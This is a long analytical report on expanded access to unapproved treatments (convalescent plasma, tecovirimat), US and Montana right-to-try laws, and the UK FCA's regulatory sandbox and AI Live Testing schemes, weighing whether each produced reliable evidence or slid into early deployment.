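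RECOVERY, a British trial of convalescent plasma several times larger than any other, found no overall benefit in hospital patients. In *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023) argue that the trial tested the wrong patients. All three had worked on the American programme. They object that some participants had been ill for up to two weeks, too late for antibodies to help, and that 494 people in the plasma group never received plasma. They also cite a review in which early use in hospital cut deaths by about 37%.

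Plasma high in antibodies may work if given early. If so, doctors in 2020 needed to know how early and how high, and the programme was a poor way to find out. It set no minimum antibody level, partly because no practical test existed at first, and over half of its patients received plasma more than three days after diagnosis. A randomised trial with a fraction of its patients could have compared early with late treatment directly. Instead, US treatment guidelines in 2022 still advised against plasma for some patients and left its value for others uncertain.

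### Could the hospitals have run a trial instead?

Expanded access may be the only option for a hospital that can't run trials, but it may also keep a hospital that can from starting one. In *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*, Gustafson, Patel and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how many of the plasma programme's 2,239 sites could run trials. They matched the sites' names with trial records on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, for the two years before the pandemic and for the months up to the emergency authorisation.

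| What the site had started | Period | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trial | March 2018 to February 2020 | 1,246 | 55.7% |
| A randomised trial of a drug or biological product | March 2018 to February 2020 | 1,018 | 45.5% |
| A randomised trial of a drug or biological product for COVID-19 | March to August 2020 | 378 | 16.9% |
| A randomised trial of convalescent plasma | March to August 2020 | 78 | 3.5% |

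The gap between 1,018 and 78 probably overstates the missed opportunity, because a hospital that tested a cancer drug in 2019 may have had no staff to spare in April 2020. The 378 sites with a randomised COVID-19 trial are a fairer guide, since they were doing this kind of research during the emergency. About 300 of them had no randomised trial of plasma, though some had presumably chosen to study other treatments, which was also valuable.

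The programme's investigators replied to such criticism in 2021, writing that most of the participating facilities "would never have been part of a clinical trial". The register supports this, as 993 of the sites had started no trial in the two years before the pandemic. Trials were also hard to run because outbreaks moved from region to region, so a hospital could prepare a trial and then run out of patients, and because plasma with a consistent antibody level was hard to find.

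This defence works for small hospitals, but it doesn't explain what happened at the big ones. Gustafson and colleagues did not know how many patients the research-heavy sites had enrolled. Senefeld and colleagues provide a rough figure of 26,008 patients enrolled at major teaching hospitals. PassITON, the US trial that Self and colleagues describe, needed 1,000 patients. It enrolled its first on 28 April 2020, less than four weeks after the programme opened, and was still under way when its protocol appeared in March 2021. One in 26 of the teaching hospitals' patients would have filled the trial, and small hospitals could have kept offering plasma to everyone who qualified.

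Some of those patients would have refused to join a trial, and some of the teaching hospitals were already running plasma trials of their own. But there were so many patients that a trial could have enrolled enough of them even if many had refused.

Paneth and colleagues make a related argument in the programme's favour, but in reply to a different critic, a review suggesting that emergency authorisations "may discourage participation in relevant clinical trials". They point out that two randomised trials of plasma came before its authorisation and 18 came between then and September 2021. They think the authorisation encouraged research by drawing attention to plasma.

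Even if that is correct, it concerns what happened after August 2020, when the expanded access programme had closed, so it can't show that the programme left trials unharmed in the five months before. The count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the later period was longer. Trials take months to set up and report, so some of the 18 had probably started before the authorisation.

### Tecovirimat: from three patients to more than 7,000

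Two years later, something similar happened with tecovirimat, an antiviral that the US government had stockpiled in case of a smallpox attack. The FDA had approved it for smallpox based on animal studies and a safety trial in 359 healthy adults, since there were no smallpox patients to test it on. From 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, also held an expanded access protocol for related infections, such as those from needle accidents in laboratories. Yu, Elmor and colleagues report in *Tecovirimat Use under Expanded Access to Treat Mpox in the United States* that three patients had received the drug under this protocol by 2022.

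Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus and can produce very painful sores. An outbreak began in May 2022, and the US eventually counted more than 30,000 cases. Expanded access was the only legal way to treat patients with tecovirimat, under a protocol that the CDC labelled "nonresearch", according to *Clinical Use of Tecovirimat (Tpoxx) for Treatment of Monkeypox Under an Investigational* (O'Laughlin, Tobolowsky and colleagues, 2022). By July 2023 the CDC had intake forms for 7,181 patients. The true number treated was higher, because doctors could start treatment before sending in the paperwork, according to the CDC's *Demographics of Patients Receiving Tecovirimat (TPOXX) for Treatment of Mpox*.

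A protocol written for a handful of accidents had become the normal way to supply the drug during an epidemic. There was a reasonable case for this. The drug was already in warehouses, patients were in severe pain, and nobody knew in May 2022 how dangerous the outbreak would be. The CDC also expected to learn something from the records, even if they were imperfect.

At first, doctors had to submit an outcome form for each patient. After doctors complained about the number and length of the forms, the CDC made this one optional at the peak of the outbreak. It eventually received outcome forms for 1,626 patients, or 22.6%, and only 1,043 of these forms covered the period after treatment.

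Better records would still not have shown whether the drug worked, because mpox usually clears up in two to four weeks without it. Patients typically started the drug about seven days after falling ill, and those with usable data recovered about ten days later, roughly 17 days into the illness. A doctor who saw patient after patient recover during a 14-day course could easily have credited the drug. Yu and colleagues conclude that their data cannot establish the drug's safety or effectiveness.

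Randomised trials did settle whether tecovirimat works for most patients. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic* (2025) reports on PALM007, in which researchers in the Democratic Republic of Congo gave 597 patients either tecovirimat or a placebo. The median time to heal was seven days with the drug and eight with the placebo, a difference that chance could explain. The trial concerned clade I, a different branch of the virus from the one in the US outbreak.

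The international STOMP trial tested tecovirimat against clade II mpox, the branch that had spread in the US. It randomised 412 adults to the drug or a placebo. By day 29, symptoms had resolved in an estimated 83% of those on tecovirimat and 84% of those on the placebo, and the drug did not reduce pain either (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*). Two other placebo-controlled trials found no benefit, according to the review *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*.

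The result surprised many specialists. Joseph Eron, who chairs the network that ran STOMP, said in a statement from ACTG (2026) that scientists had widely expected tecovirimat to work. The trial began in September 2022, four months into the outbreak, and took until December 2024 to recruit its 412 randomised patients at 49 sites in seven countries. California doctors alone had sent the CDC intake forms for 1,790 patients by July 2023. Expanded access was treating large numbers of the people the trial needed, though it wasn't necessarily what slowed the trial, since new infections also fell.

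Wide use also created a risk of resistance. A single mutation can make the virus resistant to tecovirimat, and from 2022 researchers found resistant virus in people who had never taken the drug. Treating mild cases, which the drug did not help, may therefore have made it less useful for anyone it could help.

STOMP's design shows how a regulator could have guaranteed access for exceptional patients while keeping a comparison group for everyone else. All patients with severe disease or at risk of it received tecovirimat, as did children and pregnant women, and only the others were randomised. The trial therefore did not establish whether the drug helps the sickest patients. The CDC took two years to reverse the scope creep in its own protocol. In June 2024 it moved the protocol towards STOMP's design, keeping access for patients with severe mpox or at risk of it and encouraging the rest to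 join the trial.

### Why single-patient use stayed small

Single-patient access has grown, but it is still handled one patient at a time. The FDA received about 1,200 applications a year from 2010 to 2015 and 2,288 in 2023, spread across many drugs and diseases. The form now takes a doctor about 45 minutes. Each new patient still needs a doctor willing to apply, a company willing to supply the drug and a decision by the FDA. A company could hardly build a market this way, especially since it may charge no more than its direct costs.

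In a mass programme, one decision covers everyone who meets the criteria, and each additional patient needs only a doctor and a consent form. The plasma programme had the scale and purpose of ordinary supply by summer 2020, as did the tecovirimat programme within months of the first mpox cases. Both fit the description of de facto deployment fairly well, except that the plasma programme did not last long.

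The difference matters most for the rule against interfering with trials. In April 2020, the FDA could reasonably conclude that treating 5,000 patients with plasma would not interfere with research. That conclusion did not automatically hold for 50,000, but the four criteria do not set a number of patients at which the agency must reconsider.

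## What happened when right-to-try laws took the FDA out of the decision?

Taking the FDA out of the decision does not seem to have brought unapproved drugs to many more patients. Companies still had to agree to supply the drugs, and few appear to have done so under the federal Right to Try Act of 2018. Meanwhile, the legal limits on who could get such drugs, and for what, kept loosening, most of all in Montana, where a patient no longer has to be ill.

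### What the FDA stopped deciding

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, circulated a model right-to-try bill, and 40 states had passed related laws before President Trump signed the federal Act on 30 May 2018. *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021), a briefing for Congress, describes a case that drew attention to the issue in 2014. A seven-year-old boy with cancer had an infection that no antibiotic could treat, and his doctors wanted to try an experimental antiviral drug. The FDA could have allowed it, but the manufacturer at first refused. A right-to-try law would not have changed that, because these laws do not require companies to supply a drug.

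Under the federal Act, a doctor must certify that a patient with a life-threatening disease has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed Phase 1, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use. It must also be in active development, with either an application for approval pending or a trial under way meant to show it works.

In some ways these conditions are narrower than those for expanded access. Patients could not have obtained tecovirimat through right to try during the mpox outbreak, because the FDA had already approved it for smallpox. The Act also covers only drugs and biological products, so it does not apply to medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device.

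But the term "life-threatening" is broad. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, wanted Congress to limit the law to terminal illness because many chronic conditions are life-threatening but manageable. Bodie warns that people with such conditions, including diabetes and heart disease, could take extreme risks instead of using the treatments they have. The requirement to exhaust approved treatments should exclude most of these patients, but that depends on how strictly their doctors read it.

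The FDA no longer reviews each patient's case to decide whether the evidence is good enough, whether the treatment plan makes sense, or whether access would interfere with a trial. No ethics board has to consider these questions either. The agency keeps one indirect power, because a drug stops qualifying for right to try if the FDA puts its trials on hold. But using a hold to stop one patient's bad treatment plan would also halt the research.

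The Right to Try Act requires companies to report to the FDA once a year on the doses they supplied, the number of patients, the uses, and any serious adverse events they know of. Under expanded access, they must report a serious and unexpected event immediately. The Act also restricts how the FDA can use the results when deciding whether to approve the drug. In March 2021, nearly three years after the Act passed, companies still had no deadline for their first reports because the FDA had not finished the rule that would set one.

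### Twenty-one drugs and no patient count

The FDA's yearly summaries show that companies supplied 21 drugs under the Act between 30 May 2018 and the end of 2024, according to *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*. Nobody has published the number of patients. Companies have to tell the FDA how many they treated, but the Act only requires the agency to publish the number of drugs. The FDA did not answer FactCheck.org's request for the number of patients, and the Goldwater Institute doesn't know it either. President Trump has repeatedly said the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House offered no evidence. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knows of only "a handful of reported cases".

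The number of drugs is a poor measure of how many people used them. Convalescent plasma was a single product, and more than 94,000 people received it. So 21 drugs could have reached thousands of patients, though programmes of that size would probably have been noticed. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14%, or about 33 doctors, had tried to use right to try. The sample is small, but it suggests more demand than the drug count does. However, the survey counted attempts, and some presumably failed because the company refused to provide the drug.

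Companies have good reasons to prefer the FDA's route. A company that hopes to sell a drug will need the agency's approval later, so it gains little by leaving the agency out now. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on access to unapproved drugs at New York University, says large companies avoid right to try for this reason. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said they support FDA oversight of this kind of access, and Johnson & Johnson's policy cites safety data that only the agency may have.

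Few company policies allowed for right to try, which also suggests a limited role for it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 29 drug manufacturers. According to Bodie's summary, 23 of them had published a policy on individual requests. Four of the 23 refused all requests, and another 13 would consider them but required a regulator to review each one. That left at most six companies whose published policies could allow right-to-try requests.

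The Act protected companies from most lawsuits, which removed one reason for refusing requests. It did not address short supplies or busy staff, and its cap on charges means that companies cannot make a profit to compensate for the trouble. One chief executive who had turned down requests said the company had to treat patients equally and could not do anything to slow an approval that would help hundreds or thousands of others. The FDA has a similar concern when it considers whether expanded access would interfere with a trial. Under right to try, only the company is left to consider this, and a company with less interest in finishing its trials might not.

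### Liberty, protection and who deserves the credit

Supporters of right to try argue that a dying person should be able to take a risk without asking the government. In 2007 a federal appeals court found that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, so any such right had to come from legislation.

Critics of right-to-try laws cite the FDA's 99% approval rate to show that the agency was never the obstacle. A supporter could reply that a regulator that almost always says yes provides little protection in return for the paperwork, though this leaves out the treatment plans that the FDA changes before approving them.

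The Act also gives patients less autonomy than the autonomy argument implies, since they can ask a company for a drug but have no right to receive it. Congress acknowledged in the Act's closing section that the law "only expands the scope of individual liberty and agency among patients" in limited circumstances.

Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the Act and now thinks it failed, but he credits the publicity around it with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. The dates support only part of this claim. The FDA proposed its short form in February 2015, after the first states had passed their laws but more than three years before the federal Act. The agency estimated that the form cut a doctor's paperwork from eight hours to 45 minutes. In October 2017 the FDA began letting a single member of an ethics board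 approve a patient's treatment, after Congress had told it, in a different law, to streamline that step. The state campaigns may deserve some credit for these changes, but the federal Act came too late to have caused them. The Act may have had more influence on later changes, such as the office the FDA opened in 2019 to help cancer doctors with their applications.

Critics say the Act removed protection without adding access, and they are largely right about access. The Act did remove protection in law, but this probably did little harm if few patients used it, and the published figures are too sparse to check. Four former FDA commissioners raised a different objection before the Act passed, calling it "a dangerous precedent". Montana's actions since 2018 make that warning look better founded than it did then.

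The most recent federal push for wider access is an executive order on psychedelics that President Trump issued in April 2026. FDA approval has never been the only barrier to these drugs. Psilocybin, for example, has long been under the strictest federal drug controls. The Right to Try Act doesn't lift those controls, only rules on drug approval and research. An executive order can tell agencies to move faster, but it cannot change the Act. Patients seeking a psychedelic through right to try must still have a life-threatening disease and find a company willing to supply a drug that has completed Phase 1.

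### How Montana widened its law

Montana passed an ordinary right-to-try law in 2015 and has loosened it twice since.

| Step | Who qualifies | Which products qualify | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 law | Terminally ill patients | Those that have completed Phase 1 and are still in an FDA-approved trial | Patients could get them without the FDA's permission, under state law |
| SB 422 (2023) | Any patient who has "considered all" approved options | No change | No licensing system for clinics yet |
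| SB 535 (2025) | Any patient who has "evaluated other" approved options | Those that have completed Phase 1 and are either in such a trial or have a documented safety record | Licensed treatment centres, with free pricing |
| Rules of July 2026 | No change | No change | A review board must approve each treatment protocol |

The 2023 bill passed easily, by 81 votes to 19 in the state House and 38 to 12 in the Senate, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), which campaigns for states' rights. The law firm Duane Morris (2025) notes that the bill opened the law to every patient but did not set up a way to license clinics. The 2025 bill added licensing and passed much more narrowly.

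Much of the pressure for both bills came from the longevity movement, whose members want treatments that slow ageing. Ageing is not classified as a disease, so a law that requires a diagnosis excludes the people they want to treat. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) dealt with this by adding "desired health outcomes" to the law's references to a patient's disease or condition. The chapter of the Montana Code Annotated that contains these rules is still titled "Treatments for Chronic or Terminal Illness", but its section *Patient requirements* (2025) does not mention illness.

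The legislature expanded the 2015 law's scope openly, by statute, so nobody broke the law's limits, and voters can hold the legislature responsible for the change. But the main argument for the original law does not apply to the new one. A patient with three months to live has little to lose from a drug that turns out to be dangerous, while a healthy 45-year-old who takes an anti-ageing drug could lose 40 good years. The argument from autonomy still applies, since an adult can consent to either risk. Anyone who supported the 2015 law only because dying patients have so few options has no reason to support the current version.

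### How the Montana route works

A company first asks a review board to approve its treatment. According to *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026), the only board so far charges $12,500 per application, and the Phase 1 evidence can come from as few as ten healthy people. If a drug seriously harms one person in 100, a ten-person trial has only about a 10% chance of showing even one case. Phase 1 also reveals very little about whether a drug works, and most drugs that pass it fail in a later phase. Gizmodo reported that medical ethicists raised similar objections to the 2025 bill.

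In Montana, a product does not have to be in an FDA trial if a "qualified medical institution" has documented its safety. The final rules, in the Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), define this as an institution that has evidence equivalent to a successful Phase 1 trial and works under a recognised regulator or one with comparable standards. A drug tested only abroad could therefore qualify. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, on the news site Lifespan.io, describes this documentation as an alternative to Phase 1, but the statute requires Phase 1 in every case, and the department repeated that requirement in its replies to public comments.

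A product must have passed Phase 1 and not yet have FDA approval, but the definition does not exclude a drug that later did no better than a placebo in Phase 3. A careful board would probably reject such a drug. Under the federal Act, it would normally become ineligible once its maker stopped developing it.

Each board needs at least five members, including a doctor licensed in Montana, a researcher who knows clinical outcome data, and an ethicist. No member may have a financial interest in a centre whose treatments they review. Before a centre can offer a treatment, the board must document that the treatment meets the safety standards of recognised regulators, that its risks are reasonable, that the consent procedure is understandable, and that someone has properly evaluated the alternatives. The board does not have to find that the treatment works. Boards must meet monthly and publish a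 yearly summary of approvals, serious adverse events and patient outcomes.

Infinita, an organisation based in a special economic zone in Honduras, set up the first board. Its founder, Niklas Anzinger, also runs an investment firm and a private community there that houses a gene therapy clinic. Three of the board's five members, Matt Kaeberlein, Jamie Justice and Felipe Sierra, are well known in longevity research. The others are the bioethicist Jessica Flanigan and James Burke, a Montana oncologist. The members have relevant expertise, but the conflict-of-interest rule covers only them and not Infinita. Justice, whose employer runs a longevity prize, has promised to stay out of decisions on teams connected with it. Each centre also chooses its own board, so if more boards open, a strict one could lose work to a lenient one.

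The state probably could not overrule a board. The department licenses and inspects the centres, and it can see the board's records. But SB 535 forbids state officials from blocking a patient's access to an experimental treatment or preventing a centre from providing one. The department could probably close a centre that broke the safety rules, but it would have a much harder time stopping a treatment just because it thought the board had made a mistake.

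The centre pays $10,000 to apply for a licence and $5,000 a year to renew it. It must also spend 2% of its net profits on free treatment for Montana residents or pay that share into a fund for health insurance premiums. (The law gives the department 90 days to decide on an application. When a commenter mentioned this deadline, the department replied that it did not know where the figure came from.)

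A patient needs a recommendation from their treating health care provider, and the eligibility rules do not require that provider to be independent of the centre. The draft rules would have required patients to try approved treatments first, but the department dropped this because the statute requires patients only to evaluate those treatments. A review board can clear a treatment for use outside the centre, which the department defended as a way to reach rural patients.

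Pricing is probably the most important change. Montana's earlier law let manufacturers charge no more than the product cost to make, and the federal Act has a similar cap. Companies can now set their own prices, and centres can accept any form of payment, including digital currencies. This gives companies a reason to supply patients that they lacked under the federal Act, and less reason to pay for a Phase 3 trial. Approval would still be worth far more to most companies, because it opens the national market and makes insurance coverage much more likely. Small companies should be the most tempted to stop after Phase 1 if their customers pay out of pocket and their products might fail a large trial.

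Centres must report serious adverse events to the department within five days, and the review board gets the same data. That is much faster than the yearly reports under the federal Act, though the centre's own medical director judges what counts as serious. The department rejected public proposals to make centres define their outcome measures in advance, separate the effects of a treatment from those of the underlying disease, and match follow-up to the level of risk. In several replies it explained that centres are not running clinical trials. It also declined to regulate their advertising, whereas the federal Act keeps the ban on promotion.

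Montana has openly authorised the sale of unapproved treatments, with some record-keeping required, rather than presenting those sales as a test. Kaeberlein hopes the scheme will offer a middle way between unregulated clinics and slow federal approval, with systematic data collection. The yearly summaries will contain some data, but without agreed measures or a comparison group they will be weak evidence of whether a treatment works.

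Federal law does not recognise a board's approval and still generally prohibits selling a drug before the FDA approves it. The federal Act would not protect a company that sold an anti-ageing drug at a profit to healthy people. The law firm Goodwin (2026) suggests Montana may be testing the limits of the FDA's role as gatekeeper. Large companies depend on the agency's goodwill and may well avoid Montana, as they avoided federal right to try.

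### Has anyone used it yet?

The final rules took effect on 25 July 2026. A few days later, Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of the year. In September the *Missoulian*, a Montana newspaper, reported the first approval of a drug under the new law and quoted a forecast of at least ten submissions to the review board over the following year. MATR, a local business site, reposted the story as *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). No centre is known to have opened by early December 2026, so it is possible that no patients have been treated under the new system yet.

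Montana's rules do not make clear whether medical software qualifies. They cover devices, including those that track a patient's health or monitor data, and require centres to explain the cybersecurity risks of smart devices, but they do not mention software or AI. Any device must also have completed Phase 1, although device makers usually run a small feasibility study and then a larger one, without numbered phases. The department refused a commenter's request to accept a product's development history where no formal phase applied.

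The department also said that businesses offering only diagnosis fall outside the scheme, which would exclude an AI system that just reads scans. An implant that uses AI to adjust its own electrical stimulation has a better chance of qualifying, because it treats the patient. Its maker would still have to persuade a review board that an early safety study counts as Phase 1.

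## What became of the firms and products tested in the UK FCA's sandbox?

Most firms that completed a test in the first round of the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox went on to work towards a wider launch. The largest expanded access programmes outgrew the purpose for which the FDA had allowed them. But the FCA set up its sandbox partly to get new financial products to market sooner, so growth after a test does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. It matters more whether anyone decided that the product was ready, and on what evidence.

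The British sandbox was the first of its kind, and many other regulators have since copied it. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology worldwide.

### How a firm gets in and out

A firm needs the FCA's authorisation before it can carry out regulated activities such as giving investment advice or handling payments. The sandbox opened for applications in June 2016, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes its first year. An applicant had to carry out or support financial business in the UK, have a genuinely new idea, offer consumers an identifiable benefit, need a sandbox test, and be ready to start one. The FCA accepted two cohorts of firms a year and gave each cohort a six-month test period. A case officer helped each firm plan its test.

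Most start-ups received a restricted authorisation. The FCA scaled its usual requirements down to the size of the test and barred the firm from exceeding the volumes in its testing plan. Every firm also needed an exit plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

Other safeguards depended on the product. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's market value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital so it could keep that promise. Several firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing.

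At the end of the test, the firm had to give the FCA a final report on the outcome. A start-up then needed full authorisation to trade without the test's limits, and most start-ups with a restricted authorisation obtained it. A bank that already held full authorisation did not need this second approval. Some large firms offered the product to the rest of their customers after a successful test.

This difference arises because the FCA mainly licenses firms rather than products. For a start-up, the sandbox is fairly close to approval regulation, since the FCA can look at the test and then refuse full authorisation. The FCA can also supervise an established bank's test and object to what it sees, but the bank normally needs no new permission to launch.

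In a 2018 survey, firms that had used the sandbox broadly supported it but wanted more clarity about the point of exit, according to Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018).

### What the first-year figures count

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50 firms. By October 2017, 41 of the 50 had tested or were still testing. In the first cohort, 75% of the accepted firms completed their tests, and around 90% of those were continuing towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed a test had received investment during or after it. About a third of the firms that tested had significantly changed their business model.

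These percentages describe very few firms. Ellis's *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* reported that the FCA accepted 24 of the 69 applicants to the first cohort, so 75% is 18 firms, and 90% of those is about 16. The six firms outside the 75% may not have failed, because the FCA had moved six of the 24 to the second cohort. The 16 or so firms were "continuing towards" a launch, and some may never have got there.

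The FCA openly reported problems with the tests. Banks refused accounts to a number of firms, especially those working with digital currencies or payments, and some could not run their tests as planned. Small firms struggled to find customers. One firm could not connect its product to enough banks' systems before its test period ended. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the financial requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. Most of these obstacles were unrelated to whether the product was good for customers.

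One firm used its exit plan because too few people wanted its product. The FCA lists this as a success, which seems fair, since a test is better if it can be stopped cleanly. But the FCA describes no test that ended because customers were worse off.

### Later cohorts

The FCA (2026) released figures up to March 2026 in answer to a freedom of information request. The table combines some cohorts and omits January to March 2024, which has no separate figure.

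| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 and 2 (2016–17) | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| Cohorts 3 to 7 (2017–21) | 355 | 111 | 31% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The first row shows 55 accepted firms where the 2017 report has 50, probably because the later figures count twice any firms that changed cohort. The lowest acceptance rates are somewhat uncertain because the FCA lists a firm publicly only once it starts testing, and it was still considering some applications.

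The cohorts ended in 2021. An independent review of British financial technology had recommended accepting applications all year round, according to COVER Magazine's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. The FCA has since tied the sandbox more closely to authorisation. It now gives every sandbox firm an authorisation case officer from the start, according to FF News' *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms Part of New FCA Work*. It also prioritises firms that can move quickly towards authorisation, including by applying within three months, according to the FCA's performance page *Theme 4*.

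In 2025/26, the FCA most often rejected applications to its innovation services because the firm did not need the support (59%) or its idea was not genuinely innovative (58%). Neither reason means the product is unsafe. A rejected firm can still seek authorisation in the ordinary way, or launch immediately if it already has the right licence.

The FCA has accepted roughly 200 firms into its sandbox since 2016. The launch rate of around 90% is based on 18 of them, all from the first cohort, so it doesn't measure the sandbox's record over ten years.

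### Why funding and launches are weak evidence

*Inside the regulatory sandbox*, a 2020 study by Cornelli and co-authors for the Bank for International Settlements, provides better evidence on funding than the FCA's own 40% figure. It compared the capital raised by firms in the British sandbox with that raised by firms that did not enter. Entrants raised about 15% more after joining, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The study attributes this to investors knowing more about the firms and to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty. This is consistent with what firms told the FCA about investors finding its oversight reassuring.

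Comparing entrants with other firms is better than reporting a bare percentage, but the comparison can mislead because the FCA picks the entrants. Suppose 69 firms apply and 30 of them would reach the market without help. The FCA looks for firms that are ready to test, so it might choose 24 firms, including 21 of those 30. About 88% of the accepted firms would then launch, compared with 20% of the rejected ones, even if the sandbox had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching entrants with similar firms, but they can't easily match on everything the FCA learned from an application.

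The launch rate of around 90% covers only firms that completed a test. The rate is about two-thirds for all 24 firms accepted into the first cohort.

Even a perfect estimate of the sandbox's effect on funding would not show whether customers benefit. Investors fund firms they expect to be profitable, and a lender can be profitable because its customers pay too much.

Two of the early tests did measure something closer to customer benefit. In one, a large firm and a technology company offered a tool that searched customers' current-account data for money they could afford to move into savings. Its users saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers, which the American plasma programme lacked. The savings test did not show whether users were better off overall, since someone who saves £30 a month while their credit card balance grows by £30 loses money on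 the difference in interest. In the other test, a firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. The FCA did not publish how many customers took part in either test, and it warned that swings in the value of digital currencies could cause problems at a larger scale.

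Firms testing automated financial advice took the most care over the risk to customers. In most of these tests, qualified advisers checked the software's recommendations, much as the FCA had suggested in 2015. One firm had an adviser on hand to correct the advice before the client received it. Another sent customers an automated report immediately but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. The second design tests the product under more realistic conditions, but it relies on customers to wait, and a customer who sells shares after the first message cannot easily undo the sale.

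### The two AI schemes

The FCA now runs two further schemes for AI, and only one of them involves real customers. In the other, the Supercharged Sandbox, early-stage firms experiment in a laboratory setting with synthetic data, powerful computers and technical support, so their mistakes don't harm consumers. The FCA received 132 applications for the first cohort and supported 23 firms. Firms in the second cohort were also to get access to Anthropic's Claude models, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026).

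AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* (January 2026) divides it into three phases. First, the firm discusses the system, its oversight and its main risks with the FCA. The FCA and its contractor Advai, a British AI testing company, then assess whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system in the live market, monitors it against the agreed measures, and evaluates the findings with the FCA.

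In return, the FCA mostly offers expert advice. It may also give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule, where it considers this appropriate. It does not audit or certify the system. It can end a firm's participation at any time, and the firm must go back to the FCA if the use of the AI changes materially, which is a useful guard against scope creep. The terms set no general limit on customer numbers, leaving safeguards to be worked out for each use.

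| Cohort | Firms | Uses include |
|---|---|---|
| First, from October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Debt resolution, financial advice |
| Second, from April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS | Support for investors, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detection of money laundering, identity checks |

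The lists come from the FCA (2026), and the uses in the first cohort come from an earlier FCA announcement. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, appears in both cohorts. The FCA ties participation to a particular use of AI, so the firm's second place could be for a new product rather than an extension of the first test.

As of early December 2026, the FCA had not yet published its evaluation of Live Testing. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) promised one for spring 2026. The January 2026 terms moved the date to the end of the year because testing and evaluating a model can take months, and the FCA now expects to publish the evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The second cohort therefore began before anyone outside could read a full account of the first.

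The FCA published some lessons earlier, on 19 October 2026, as examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from both AI schemes, in its *AI in financial services* (2026). According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance covers governance, operational resilience and the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones. The examples should help other firms, but they don't measure how customers fared in the tests.

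The evaluation may not provide that estimate either. The measures the FCA proposed in 2025 include the number of firms that successfully test, the types of model, the possible market impact, and "evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets". It would be just as useful to know how many systems firms withdrew, and how many customers got a worse result than the bank's existing process would have given them.

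### Is Live Testing a test or an early deployment?

The FCA's terms describe Live Testing as being about "deployment of AI systems in controlled live market environments". In *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), the FCA invites firms that are ready to test "with a view to imminent market deployment". On this account, a firm tests by deploying under supervision, then deploys more widely soon afterwards.

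The scheme also moved slightly towards deployment between the proposal and the revised terms. In April 2025 the FCA wanted to explore the challenges that firms face "before live AI deployment", and by January 2026 it had changed this to "before and during". The FCA originally proposed that applicants show "effective pre-deployment testing", but under the revised terms they need to show only "some", along with plans to deploy within the next few months. This may just be loose drafting, since the FCA still reviews each firm's tests before the live phase, but a firm could meet the newer wording with noticeably less evidence.

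Live Testing has several features of a real test, but "supervised early deployment" is a more accurate description because the scheme does not end with a decision. Each firm agrees in advance which risks to watch and how to measure them, each cohort runs for about six months, and specialists examine the results. But the FCA expects participants to hold any authorisation they need before they join, so there is no restricted licence to upgrade and no approval to refuse. The 2025 proposal already referred to "the continued deployment of the tested AI systems".

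The scheme has attracted little outright opposition. The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, and its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes them as supportive. Many came from companies that stood to gain from the scheme. The respondents included Advai, as well as NatWest and Palindrome, which later took part.

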